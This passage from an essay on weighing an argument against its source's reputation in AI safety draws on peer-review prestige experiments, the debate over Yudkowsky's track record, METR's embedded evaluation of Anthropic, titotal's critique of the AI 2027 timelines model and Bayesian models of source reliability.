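Knowing a subject can still help. Burgman and colleagues note that experts generally estimate facts in their own field better than lay people do. DellaVigna and Pope's academics beat business students and online workers at forecasting the size of the results, but not at ranking the 15 conditions. These studies found a weak link between reputation and accuracy among people who already know the subject.

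In the opening case, the assessor should therefore check whether the little-known analyst understands how laboratories score biology tests. If so, the analyst's lack of citations is only a small reason for doubt. A large following would do little to make up for not understanding the scoring.

Expertise is most useful where people get fast, clear feedback on their own judgements. Weather forecasters are the standard example. They estimate the probability of rain, find out within days whether it rained, and know that the forecast was theirs. Gardner and Tetlock rank them and professional bridge players among the best-calibrated professional groups studied. Experts do worse when feedback is weak or they face a new kind of situation.

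AI safety includes work with quick feedback and work without it. An engineer who often predicts whether training runs will fail learns the results quickly and can improve. An evaluator who writes down a new model's likely test scores before running the tests gets feedback with each release. But someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next twenty years learns almost nothing from events in the meantime. A laboratory that wrongly judges a model safe to release may also never discover its mistake. A famous researcher may have learned to build excellent models through years of quick feedback but have had no practice at forecasting how those models will affect society.

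These experiments tested forecasts and estimates, not whether well-known organisations report their measurements more honestly or keep better records than obscure ones. An assessor may reasonably believe a laboratory known for careful work when it reports running a test 500 times, while giving no extra weight to its prediction about the next model.

### How a name changes the reading

Reputation can also affect how people judge an argument they can read for themselves. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, tested this with a finance paper by two members of their team. Vernon Smith was a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. Both worked at the same institute, so differing affiliations could not influence the reviewers.

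The editor of the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. Some saw only Smith's name, some only Inoua's, and some no name at all. In the main comparison the invitation named no author, and reviewers saw a name only when they opened the manuscript. The name therefore could not affect who agreed to review. The 313 reviewers in this comparison made these recommendations:

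| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

The odds of a reviewer recommending "reject" were about six and a half times as high under Inoua's name as under Smith's. About a fifth of reviewers who saw Inoua's name agreed that the data supported the conclusions, compared with just over a third of those who saw no name and around three-fifths of those who saw Smith's.

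Reviewers had little to gain from flattering Smith, who would never learn who they were. Huber and colleagues think a halo effect is more likely, in which a good impression of a person spreads to things the observer has not checked. Some of the difference may be reasonable. If a reviewer can't verify a step in a proof, the author's past work is a fair reason to trust it more or less. But this can hardly justify such a large gap in their judgments of whether the data support the conclusions, since every reviewer had the same paper.

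The study covers one paper in one field, with an unusually wide gap in fame between the two authors. Nobody knows what the correct verdict on the paper was, so the results show that names influenced the reviewers but not which group was right. The penalty for the unknown author also depended on when reviewers saw the name. When the invitation named Inoua, the people who agreed to review were more lenient, and their verdicts no longer differed significantly from those on the anonymous version. Smith's advantage over the anonymous version remained.

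Naming Smith also attracted more readers. Of the researchers who replied to the invitation, 38.5% accepted when it named Smith, compared with 30.7% when it named no one and 28.5% when it named Inoua. An assessor who chooses what to read by the author's name may therefore miss a good argument.

An assessor who reads an argument knowing that it comes from a famous laboratory can easily count the laboratory's reputation twice. The reputation makes the argument look stronger, and the assessor may then add the reputation as a further reason to believe the conclusion.

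### AI models as judges

AI models also respond to prestige, so an assessor may not avoid this by having one do the first reading. *Prestige over merit* (2025) audited models that acted as peer reviewers, and its most robust finding was that they penalized authors from less prestigious institutions. The effects of authors' demographic traits were often small, varied between models and sometimes ran in the opposite direction. The paper suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid demographic bias without correcting for institutional prestige. No human reviewers assessed the same manuscripts, so the results don't show whether models are more or less biased than people.

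*Justice in Judgment* (2025) gives examples of how affiliations show up in reviews written by language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite frequently raised a lower-ranked affiliation as a possible concern, but never mentioned a higher-ranked one. QwQ-32B sometimes praised the higher-ranked affiliation and gave that version of the paper a better rating. In a few cases it overcompensated by mentioning the lower-ranked affiliation and then giving that version the better rating. Both models are old, and current ones may behave differently.

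An assessor can measure this bias directly in a model, because a model, unlike a person, can read the same text repeatedly with no memory of having seen it before. The assessor can submit the text several times each under a famous name, an unknown name and no name, then compare the average ratings. If the ratings differ by more than repeated runs under the same name do, the name is affecting the model's judgment.

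### Reading without the name

The most direct remedy is masked reading, which means judging an argument without knowing who made it. A colleague removes the names, affiliations, logos, acknowledgements and phrases such as "in our earlier work" from a copy of the text. The assessor reads the copy and writes down a verdict before learning who the author is.

Many scientific venues already review papers this way. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compared 71 leading computer science conferences, which had published 21,535 articles. Newcomers to a conference had a smaller share of its articles if reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for the conference's size, age and reputation. This fits with *Nobel and novice*, but it is weaker evidence because the organisers chose their own review methods and the conferences may have differed in other ways.

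Masking fails if the reader can work out who the author is. Huber and colleagues kept their paper off the internet until they had all the reviews, so that nobody could find the authors by searching for the title. An assessor in AI safety rarely has that option. Blog posts and preprints are already online, a system card describes a named product, and specialists may recognise each other's favourite arguments. An AI model may even have been trained on the original. In their conference abstract, *Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers’ Willingness to Review*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues still support masked review for finance but say it is "not a panacea".

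If the original is too easy to recognise, a colleague can restate the argument in plain words, keeping every number and step. This hides the style as well as the name, though the colleague may make the argument better or worse. After giving a verdict, the assessor should guess the author and, if the guess is right, treat the reading as unmasked.

Masking also hides facts the assessor needs. In the opening case, a masked copy would not show that the laboratory has the transcripts of its tests, or that it has a commercial interest in the result. Revealing the name partway through the assessment solves most of this problem. The assessor first judges, without the name, whether the conclusion follows from the stated evidence, then looks at the name to decide how far to believe the statements that rest on the source's word alone.

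### The argument over Yudkowsky's track record

Masking is little help when deciding whether to adopt a prominent person's probability, because the person's judgement is then most of the evidence. People in AI safety argued publicly about such a case in 2022, after Eliezer Yudkowsky began to write that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Yudkowsky, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had done the most to develop and popularise concern about AI risk. Garfinkel (2022), in *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, argued that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate no more weight than that of any other smart person who has thought about AI risk for a long time. Garfinkel still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments and took the risk seriously.

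In the post, Garfinkel lists six examples from Yudkowsky's past but calls only the first two fairly clear-cut. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected a small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third example is a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky imagined a small team achieving a sudden breakthrough with little computing power. Garfinkel observed that by 2022, huge amounts of computing power and data had been central to progress, which fit Hanson's side better. He added that Hanson had praised Cyc, an AI project that now looked like a dead end. The other three examples are that Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive, relied on a disputed argument from decision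 theory, and did not publicly acknowledge this mixed record.

Garfinkel called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a full review would look better for Yudkowsky, which limits what the examples can show. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes twenty predictions at 90% confidence will still get two wrong on average, and a critic could select only those two. Critics of the post objected that the clearest examples came from Yudkowsky's late teens and early twenties, and that Yudkowsky had long since disowned them. Garfinkel later accepted that the post had not done enough to support its main claim about deference, but still thought the record showed a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

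The AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident but rejected Garfinkel's conclusion. In new fields, Ngo wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Many people have cleaner records only because they never made a large claim. Ngo thought the main reason to defer on such questions was to learn which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky had been unusually good at finding those. As evidence, Ngo cited the effective altruism community's strong shift towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade. The debate took place in that community, and if its members moved because they deferred to Yudkowsky, as Garfinkel feared many did, the shift is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was right.

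Ngo also raised a problem with scoring people by their stated probabilities. Some people report what their own analysis suggests, while others first adjust their number towards what everyone else thinks. The second group will often look better calibrated, even though their numbers add little new information. Assessors who defer to the best calibrated people may therefore be deferring to people who are deferring to others, like the later researchers in an information cascade.

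Garfinkel answered that an innovative thinker doesn't necessarily give reliable probabilities, and that the difference between a 5% and a 99% risk matters. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gave the example of a funder choosing between AI and biosecurity. If AI is 99.99% likely to kill everyone, work to prevent extinction from pandemics makes a difference in only one case in 10,000. If the figure is 50%, that work makes a difference in half of cases, so it is 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo replied that a funder should divide money between a few coherent views of the world and spend each share according to that view, rather than take such numbers one at a time.

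Tetlock's research suggests that Garfinkel and Ngo were each right about a different use of reputation. In WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock says that hedgehogs made more than their share of the most far-sighted predictions, but were clearly less accurate than foxes on average. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he says that political experts are very good at posing insightful questions and imagining possible futures, but not at forecasting. Being early on an important idea is therefore a good reason to read a bold thinker's next idea carefully, but a much weaker reason to adopt that thinker's probability.

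Neither side had a track record in the strict sense, because nobody in the exchange had scored a full set of predictions. To establish one, an assessor would have to collect every dated prediction Yudkowsky made, only then check which came true, and do the same for the people they might trust instead.

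## Checking an argument from a little-known source

Reputation is a weak guide to who is right, so an assessor who can follow an argument has good reason to read it. Yudkowsky went further in 2007 and claimed that "argument screens off authority", meaning that someone who fully understands an argument has very little left to learn from the standing of the person who made it.

One fact screens off another if knowing the first makes the second uninformative. Yudkowsky's example is a garden sprinkler that runs for part of the night and makes the pavement slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night has some reason to walk carefully. Once they see the sprinkler running, they learn nothing more from the time of day, because night makes the pavement slippery only through the sprinkler.

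Yudkowsky described expert opinion as a similar chain, from truth to argument to expert belief. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who encounter those arguments come to believe it. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, which is useful to people who haven't seen the arguments but much less useful to people who have.

Suppose a famous geologist and a teenager with a criminal record each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. A sensible person will believe the geologist more readily. But if both then give equally good technical arguments, with references that check out, Yudkowsky thinks the geologist is at most slightly more believable.

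The claim holds only if the assessor can judge the whole argument. The assessor must know enough to follow every step, since otherwise, as Yudkowsky put it, technical arguments are "just impressive noises". The argument must also contain everything the expert's belief rests on. The economist Robin Hanson replied that full technical cases are rare, and that the arguments people present are often a small part of what convinced them. Another reader gave global warming as a counterexample, because so many observations bear on it that a lay person who tries to check them all will probably do worse than one who tries to work out which authority to trust.

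### What authority still adds

An expert may have data that nobody else has seen. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff, figures on training and computing power, and results from unreleased models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

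The blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace of AI development had not changed, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models ruled this out, but they were not public, so an assessor could have checked every line of the argument without finding a mistake. Anthropic's own public report was also a poor guide, because METR found that it "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

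Experts also make checks that they never write up, and they know rival explanations that a newcomer would miss. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. An outsider who had seen only the poll might have taken the figure of 12 at face value. Yudkowsky agreed that experience should count. He thought that if he and the statistician E. T. Jaynes made the same statement about probability, people should believe Jaynes slightly more, because Jaynes had fifty more years of experience. But Yudkowsky had also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and in that case the algebra was enough to show who was right.

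Readers of METR's report can't judge its whole argument, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal. Redactions mattered less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said there that, apart from exceptions marked in the text, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

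More evidence of this kind is coming. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six METR staff access like that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations. When an evaluator's conclusion rests on what it saw inside a laboratory, readers have to rely heavily on its reputation for care and candour.

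### Whether a lay reader should trust their own judgement

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander doubts that lay people can tell when they have understood an argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote the history of the ancient world. Velikovsky's case seemed obviously correct to him. A rebuttal then seemed just as obviously correct, and so did the reply to the rebuttal. Other cranks were almost as persuasive, though their theories contradicted one another. Alexander decided to accept what professors of ancient history believe.

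This policy is sound for a reader who would find a false argument as convincing as a true one, because being convinced is then no evidence that the argument is true (a likelihood ratio of 1). Alexander applied it only to subjects he knew little about, and especially to arguments well known for being deceptive.

Assessors can test how well they judge arguments in a subject. A colleague can collect twenty old disputes that have since been settled and hide the outcomes. The assessor then reads both sides of each dispute and picks a winner. Someone who is right only about ten times has done no better than guessing, and has no reason to rely on their sense of a good argument in that subject.

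Gregory Lewis, a doctor and biosecurity researcher, defended a broader kind of deference in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He argues that a person's opinion is no more likely to be accurate because it is their own, so they should usually adopt the view of the relevant experts. He also warns that most people who think they have spotted the experts' mistake are wrong. Lewis still wants people to think for themselves, and he distinguishes between what a person would believe from their own reading of the arguments and what they believe after taking everyone else's opinion into account. A researcher can therefore keep developing an unpopular argument while acting on the majority view.

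Yudkowsky argued against this kind of modesty in the book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). Experts can stay wrong together if nobody gains by correcting them. An investor who notices that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which also corrects the price, but someone who notices a central bank's mistake has no such opportunity. Yudkowsky had long thought that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money, and took Japan's better growth after the bank changed course in 2013 as confirmation. Yudkowsky also answered the objection that cranks feel certain too, saying that dreamers often believe they are awake, yet this gives people who are awake little reason to doubt it.

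One favourable example can't show how often outsiders beat central banks. Yudkowsky had also been following economists who criticised the bank, so he was still deciding which experts to believe. Lewis's rule has a different weakness in AI safety, where there is often no expert consensus to adopt. Specialists have no settled view, for example, on whether the laboratory in the opening case scored its test correctly. The assessor has to choose between two parties who both know more about the test than the assessor does.

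In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree. The table applies them to the opening case.

| Kind of evidence | What the assessor can ask |
|---|---|
| The arguments on each side | Has the laboratory answered the point about refusals, or only repeated its score? |
| Agreement from other experts | Has any other evaluator rescored the test? |
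| Appraisals of the experts, including credentials | Who has examined the work of either party, and what did they think of it? |
| Interests and biases | What does the laboratory gain from a low score, and the analyst from a scandal? |
| Track records | How many of each party's earlier claims have held up? |

Goldman did not expect novices to judge technical arguments directly, but they can often see that one expert has answered the other's objections while the other has left some unanswered. Quick, fluent answers are less reliable evidence, since they may only show skill in debate. Goldman also thought extra supporters add no further evidence if they would have agreed with their leader whatever the leader said.

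Goldman put the most hope in track records. Few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can go outside on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. In AI safety, a lay person can likewise check a forecast of next year's test scores against the actual results.

### Why good prose is a weaker sign

Readers have long used writing quality as a shortcut for judging technical papers. Before AI could write well, producing a clear and fluent paper took effort and usually some understanding, so fluency was modest evidence of competence, though relying on it was unfair to researchers working in a second language.

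Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still does in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, published in *Science* in December 2025. They used the wording of abstracts from about two million preprints, posted to three repositories between 2018 and mid-2024, to estimate which researchers had begun writing with AI. Those researchers then posted about a third more papers in one repository and over 50% more in the other two. The gains were largest for researchers in Asia, which suggests that AI made it easier for them to write in English.

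The more important result for an assessor is that the link between style and quality depended on apparent AI use. Among papers apparently written without AI, those with more complex language were more likely to be published later in a journal or at a conference, but the reverse was true among papers apparently written with AI.

The method has limits because a detector based on abstracts will misclassify some authors, and publication is only a rough measure of merit. Authors with weaker results may also have been more likely to use AI, in which case the AI did not make their papers worse. But an assessor who sees only the finished text faces the same mixture of authors, so the quality of the English is a poor reason to believe or ignore an unknown author.

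Organisers of scientific conferences have begun to look for other signs of understanding. The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee limited each author to five submissions and required a video of an author explaining each paper. It also publishes the submissions with their authors' names. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. The two previous conferences each drew about 800 submissions, and the public list for 2027 had reached 1,665 by November 2026.

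The names rule out masked reading, but the committee apparently thought it more important that authors answer publicly for what they submit. A video also doesn't prove that a theorem is correct, since a person can understand a flawed argument and explain it well. An assessor can do somewhat better by talking to an unknown author and asking what would happen if one assumption changed. Someone who worked the argument out will usually have an answer or know how to find one.

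### Six checks, cheapest first

An assessor rarely has time to verify everything in an argument. The checks below go roughly from least to most effort, and the assessor can stop when the next one is unlikely to change the decision.

1. Restate the argument as numbered steps in your own words, and add any assumption it needs but doesn't mention. If a step resists restating, you haven't understood it, or there is nothing there to understand.
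2. Find the step that carries the weight. Suppose that each step in turn is false, and see whether the conclusion survives.
3. Test that step with arithmetic, an extreme value or a case where you already know the answer.
4. Rerun the code, or recalculate the result from the data. AI coding agents have made this much cheaper, though someone still has to check that the agent ran the right thing.
5. Send your restatement to the authors under criticism and ask which step they reject. This takes little of your time but may take weeks of waiting.
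6. Pay a competent person who expects the argument to fail to attack it.

Suppose the laboratory's test in the opening case had 100 questions. The model refused 40, answered the other 60 and got 45 right. It scores 45% if refusals count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. The specialists scored 60%. The analyst concludes that the model beat the specialists.

Restating the argument shows that the analyst's conclusion depends on an unstated assumption, that the 60 questions the model answered were as hard as the 40 it refused. To test this, the assessor needs only one more column of figures, the specialists' scores on the same 60 questions. If the specialists got 48 of those right and 12 of the other 40, they scored 80% on the questions the model answered, so the model did slightly worse than they did. The laboratory's figure of 45% would still be misleading, because it counts the model's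 unwillingness to answer as inability. Both parties would then have overstated their case.

The famous source's argument needs the same checks. Readers can easily defer to an authority they agree with and demand arguments only when they disagree. Setting the number of checks before reading either side makes this harder to do.

### An amateur's critique of a famous forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. Its website had almost a million visitors in a few weeks. The group supported the story with a model that estimates when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. Hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including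 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, although some saw only parts of it.

In June 2025 a pseudonymous blogger called titotal published a long critique of the model. Titotal was a computational physicist who claimed no expertise in AI and had done the work in their spare time. Anyone who judged the two sides by reputation would have ignored the critique, even though titotal had read the roughly 300 lines of code and had asked Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, to check a draft for factual errors.

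The simpler version of the model used METR's measurements of time horizons. It started in 2025 with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that an AI could complete 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. The horizon first doubled in 4.5 months. In one of the model's main scenarios, each doubling then took 10% less time than the one before, so the second took about 4.1 months and the third about 3.6.

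The doubling times form a geometric series. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as its predecessor, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (1 − *r*^*n*) / (1 − *r*) months.

When *r* is less than 1, *r*^*n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so infinitely many doublings take only *T*/(1 − *r*) months. With *T* at 4.5 and *r* at 0.9, that is 45 months, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon less than four years after it starts.

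The formula does not include the starting horizon. Suppose the AI of 2025 could do only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds. It would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. At a steady 4.5 months each, they would take more than thirteen years. On the shrinking schedule they take 44 months, and the horizon then goes from 15 minutes to infinity in one month. A Reddit user set the starting horizon to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, which mixes several curves and many parameter values, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

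Titotal acknowledged that an odd curve can be a fair approximation over a short period, but found few reasons to prefer this one. One of the authors' arguments for it, about the shrinking delay between building a model and releasing it, supported the opposite conclusion, if it was valid at all. Titotal also drew six curves that arguably fit the same data, if one accepts plausible reasons for leaving out some of the measurements. Their predictions for when a superhuman coder would arrive ranged from within a year to never.

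Comparing the write-up with the code revealed other problems. According to the code, AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022, though one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools added only 3% to 30%. A graph the authors had shared widely did not come from the model. For the more complex version, the authors described fitting a curve to scores on an AI research test, but the simulation used the forecasters' estimates instead. Titotal at first called this description a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised after finding the estimates in one of the write-up's tables.

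### What the authors conceded and disputed

The authors had offered bounties for finding errors, a cheap way to get hostile reviews, and they paid titotal $500. They agreed that the graph misrepresented the model, dropped the argument about release delays, and accepted that they should have explained the role of their own estimates more clearly. They first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median date, but Lifland later amended this to say that it plausibly would.

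The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives figures for the corrections. The implausible speed-up since 2022 came from a bug, and fixing it moved the median by about nine months. Another critic, Peter Johnson, had also earned $500. After the project dealt with all the faults that titotal and Johnson found, and a few it found itself, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

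They kept the accelerating curve, and now thought it should have had more than the 45% weight they originally gave it. By the definition they use, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of computing power and research, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any steady doubling. They also argued that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so progress on one long task carries over to others.

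They replied that nobody should change the starting horizon without also changing the speed of the first doubling. They think the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI should start with a much slower one. By that rule, an AI that began at 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its first doubling, and the absurd result disappears. The reply is reasonable, but it only shows that the curve can be made consistent, and titotal wanted to know why anyone should believe it. On the original settings, the horizon would eventually go from a thousand years of work to ten thousand in about five weeks, and titotal could see nothing in ordinary AI development that would cause this.

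The two sides also disagreed about how useful a weak model is. Titotal objected to people basing life decisions on a "shoddy" model and declined to offer an alternative. The authors replied that everyone who chooses a career relies on some guess about AI, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response by another blogger, accepts much of the critique but defends using imperfect models. Its author had already distrusted the accelerating curve and had set its probability to about zero when trying out the code.

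A lay assessor could have settled part of this dispute by adding up the series, which takes only school algebra and gives a result nobody contests. Whether AI progress will actually accelerate in this way is an empirical question that no one can settle from the algebra or the code.

### The forecasts after the critique

On the last day of 2025, AI Futures Project released a rebuilt model that forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported the model's typical dates to Japanese readers as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. Kokotajlo's own median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

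In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses". One was that people strongly disagreed about whether the trend would accelerate, which could lead to vastly different predictions. Titotal had criticized the model on the same point fourteen months earlier. Lifland and his co-authors now preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up engineers at AI companies.

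METR published its report on Anthropic on 5 November. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts sharply earlier and named the report as the biggest reason. They calculated from it that progress at Anthropic was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They now forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is harder to reach than automated coding, so the change in their forecasts is larger than the dates alone suggest.

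| Forecast | Milestone | Central date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | August 2027 | AI Futures Project |
| Same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | November 2029 | AI Futures Project |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | May 2031 | 一色 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | AI Futures Project |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 (Kokotajlo) | Lifland and colleagues |
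| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (all authors) | Lifland and colleagues |

The return to 2027 does not show that titotal was wrong. Titotal had argued that the 2025 model gave poor grounds for its date, and the authors' corrections moved that date by more than two years. The new forecast rests mainly on measurements from inside Anthropic that did not exist in 2025. As late as August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the authors' revised modelling gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

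Titotal's critique did not show that the 2027 forecast was wrong. An argument can fail even though its conclusion is true. METR, for example, rejected Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 but still agreed that the risk was very low. In June 2025, an assessor who believed the 2027 forecast only because of the model should have returned to the view they would have held without it. One who also had other reasons, such as the opinions of researchers inside the laboratories, should have lowered their confidence by less. The critique gave neither assessor grounds to conclude that superhuman AI was far away, and titotal did not endorse any of the six alternative curves.

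The date is still uncertain. The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development, and it was published quickly, with a warning that the modelling might contain errors. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, the blogger who found METR's results unsurprising, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Outsiders will find the November forecast harder to check than the 2025 model. Titotal could open that model's code and change a number, but most of the evidence behind METR's estimate is redacted.

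## Combining the argument and the source's reputation into a probability

When an assessor cannot fully check an argument, some of their confidence has to rest on the person who made it. The assessor can combine the argument and the person's reputation using Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. They multiply the odds of the claim before the evidence by the evidence's likelihood ratio.

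In the opening case, the claim is that the laboratory's model lacks the dangerous capability. Suppose the assessor starts with 50% confidence in this claim, or odds of 1 to 1, and the laboratory then reports "no dangerous capability". The assessor estimates that the laboratory would publish such a report 75% of the time if the model lacked the capability and 25% of the time if the model had it. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3 to 1 and the confidence to 75%.

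The 25% is the harder figure to estimate, because it covers every way a capable model could get a clean report, from weak testing to faulty grading. It also depends on the laboratory's reputation. If the assessor had good reason to think the laboratory was unusually careful and candid, and so put the figure at 10%, the ratio would be 7.5 and the confidence 88%.

### Why the source limits the argument

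Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, show how the strength of a message and the reliability of its source combine into a single likelihood ratio. The top half of the ratio is

P(report | true) = P(report | true, reliable) × P(reliable) + P(report | true, unreliable) × P(unreliable),

and the bottom half is the same sum with "false" in place of "true". Reliability multiplies the strength of the message, so the value of a good reputation depends on what the source reports.

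A partly reliable source can raise confidence only so far. Suppose a source has a 60% chance of being perfectly reliable and otherwise answers yes or no at random. It will affirm a true claim 80% of the time (60% plus half of 40%) and a false one 20% of the time. Its affirmation is therefore four times as likely if the claim is true, which raises an assessor's probability from 50% to 80%. The source cannot raise it further by describing more impressive evidence, because there is still a 40% chance that the description means nothing. A laboratory whose testing is in doubt therefore gains little by stating its conclusion more forcefully.

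### When a surprising report lowers trust

So far we have treated the source's reliability as a fixed number, but a report can also change our estimate of it. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann modelled this in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), where they asked how far results from doubtful instruments can confirm a hypothesis. They later applied the same approach to testimony. In their model, a reliable source always reports the truth, an unreliable one answers at random, and the assessor doesn't know which kind they are dealing with.

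Call the assessor's confidence in the claim *h* and their trust in the source *r*. A reliable source affirms the claim only if it is true, which has probability *hr*. An unreliable source affirms it half the time, which has probability (1 − *r*)/2. Once the source has affirmed the claim, the assessor's trust becomes

*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)/2),

and their confidence in the claim becomes

*h*(1 + *r*)/2 / (*hr* + (1 − *r*)/2).

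| Confidence before | Trust before | Confidence after | Trust after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 50% | 96% | 64% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 17% |
| 10% | 90% | 68% | 64% |

The first row matches the laboratory's report. In the third row, an unfamiliar source makes a claim that the assessor thought very unlikely, and the assessor ends up believing the claim somewhat more and the source much less. Trust in a source falls whenever its claim seemed less likely than not, because a source that answers by coin toss makes improbable claims more often than one that tells the truth.

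This puts little-known critics at a disadvantage. An assessor who expects a famous laboratory to score its tests correctly will lose trust in an unknown analyst who says otherwise, before even reading the argument. That inference is reasonable up to a point, but it relies on the assessor's own opinion, which may be wrong. If another source of the same kind independently makes the same claim, the confidence in the third row rises from 25% to 50%, and trust in the first source recovers from 17% to 33%.

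Applying the formulas again to a report that only repeats the first would be a mistake. If the laboratory restated its finding in a press release and the assessor treated this as new evidence, the assessor's confidence in the finding would rise from 75% to 90% and their trust in the laboratory from 50% to 60%, even though nobody had run a new test.

In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested whether a source's claims change how much people trust it. Participants rated a source's reliability from 0 to 10, then rated it again after learning what it had claimed, such as that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Among 131 people recruited largely through a Swedish university, unexpected claims lowered trust by about 1.1 points and expected ones raised it by about half a point. A repeat with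 79 people recruited online also found that expected claims raised trust, but the result for unexpected claims was inconclusive. Collins and colleagues warn that revising trust this way could drive groups apart, because each group will discount whoever disagrees with it.

### Allowing for a source's interests

A source that answers at random is a poor model of a laboratory with a product to sell. *The Bias-and-Expertise Model* (Young and de-Wit, 2025) allows a source to be biased as well as ignorant. In this model, a biased source affirms whatever suits its side, an unbiased expert reports the truth, and an unbiased non-expert answers at random.

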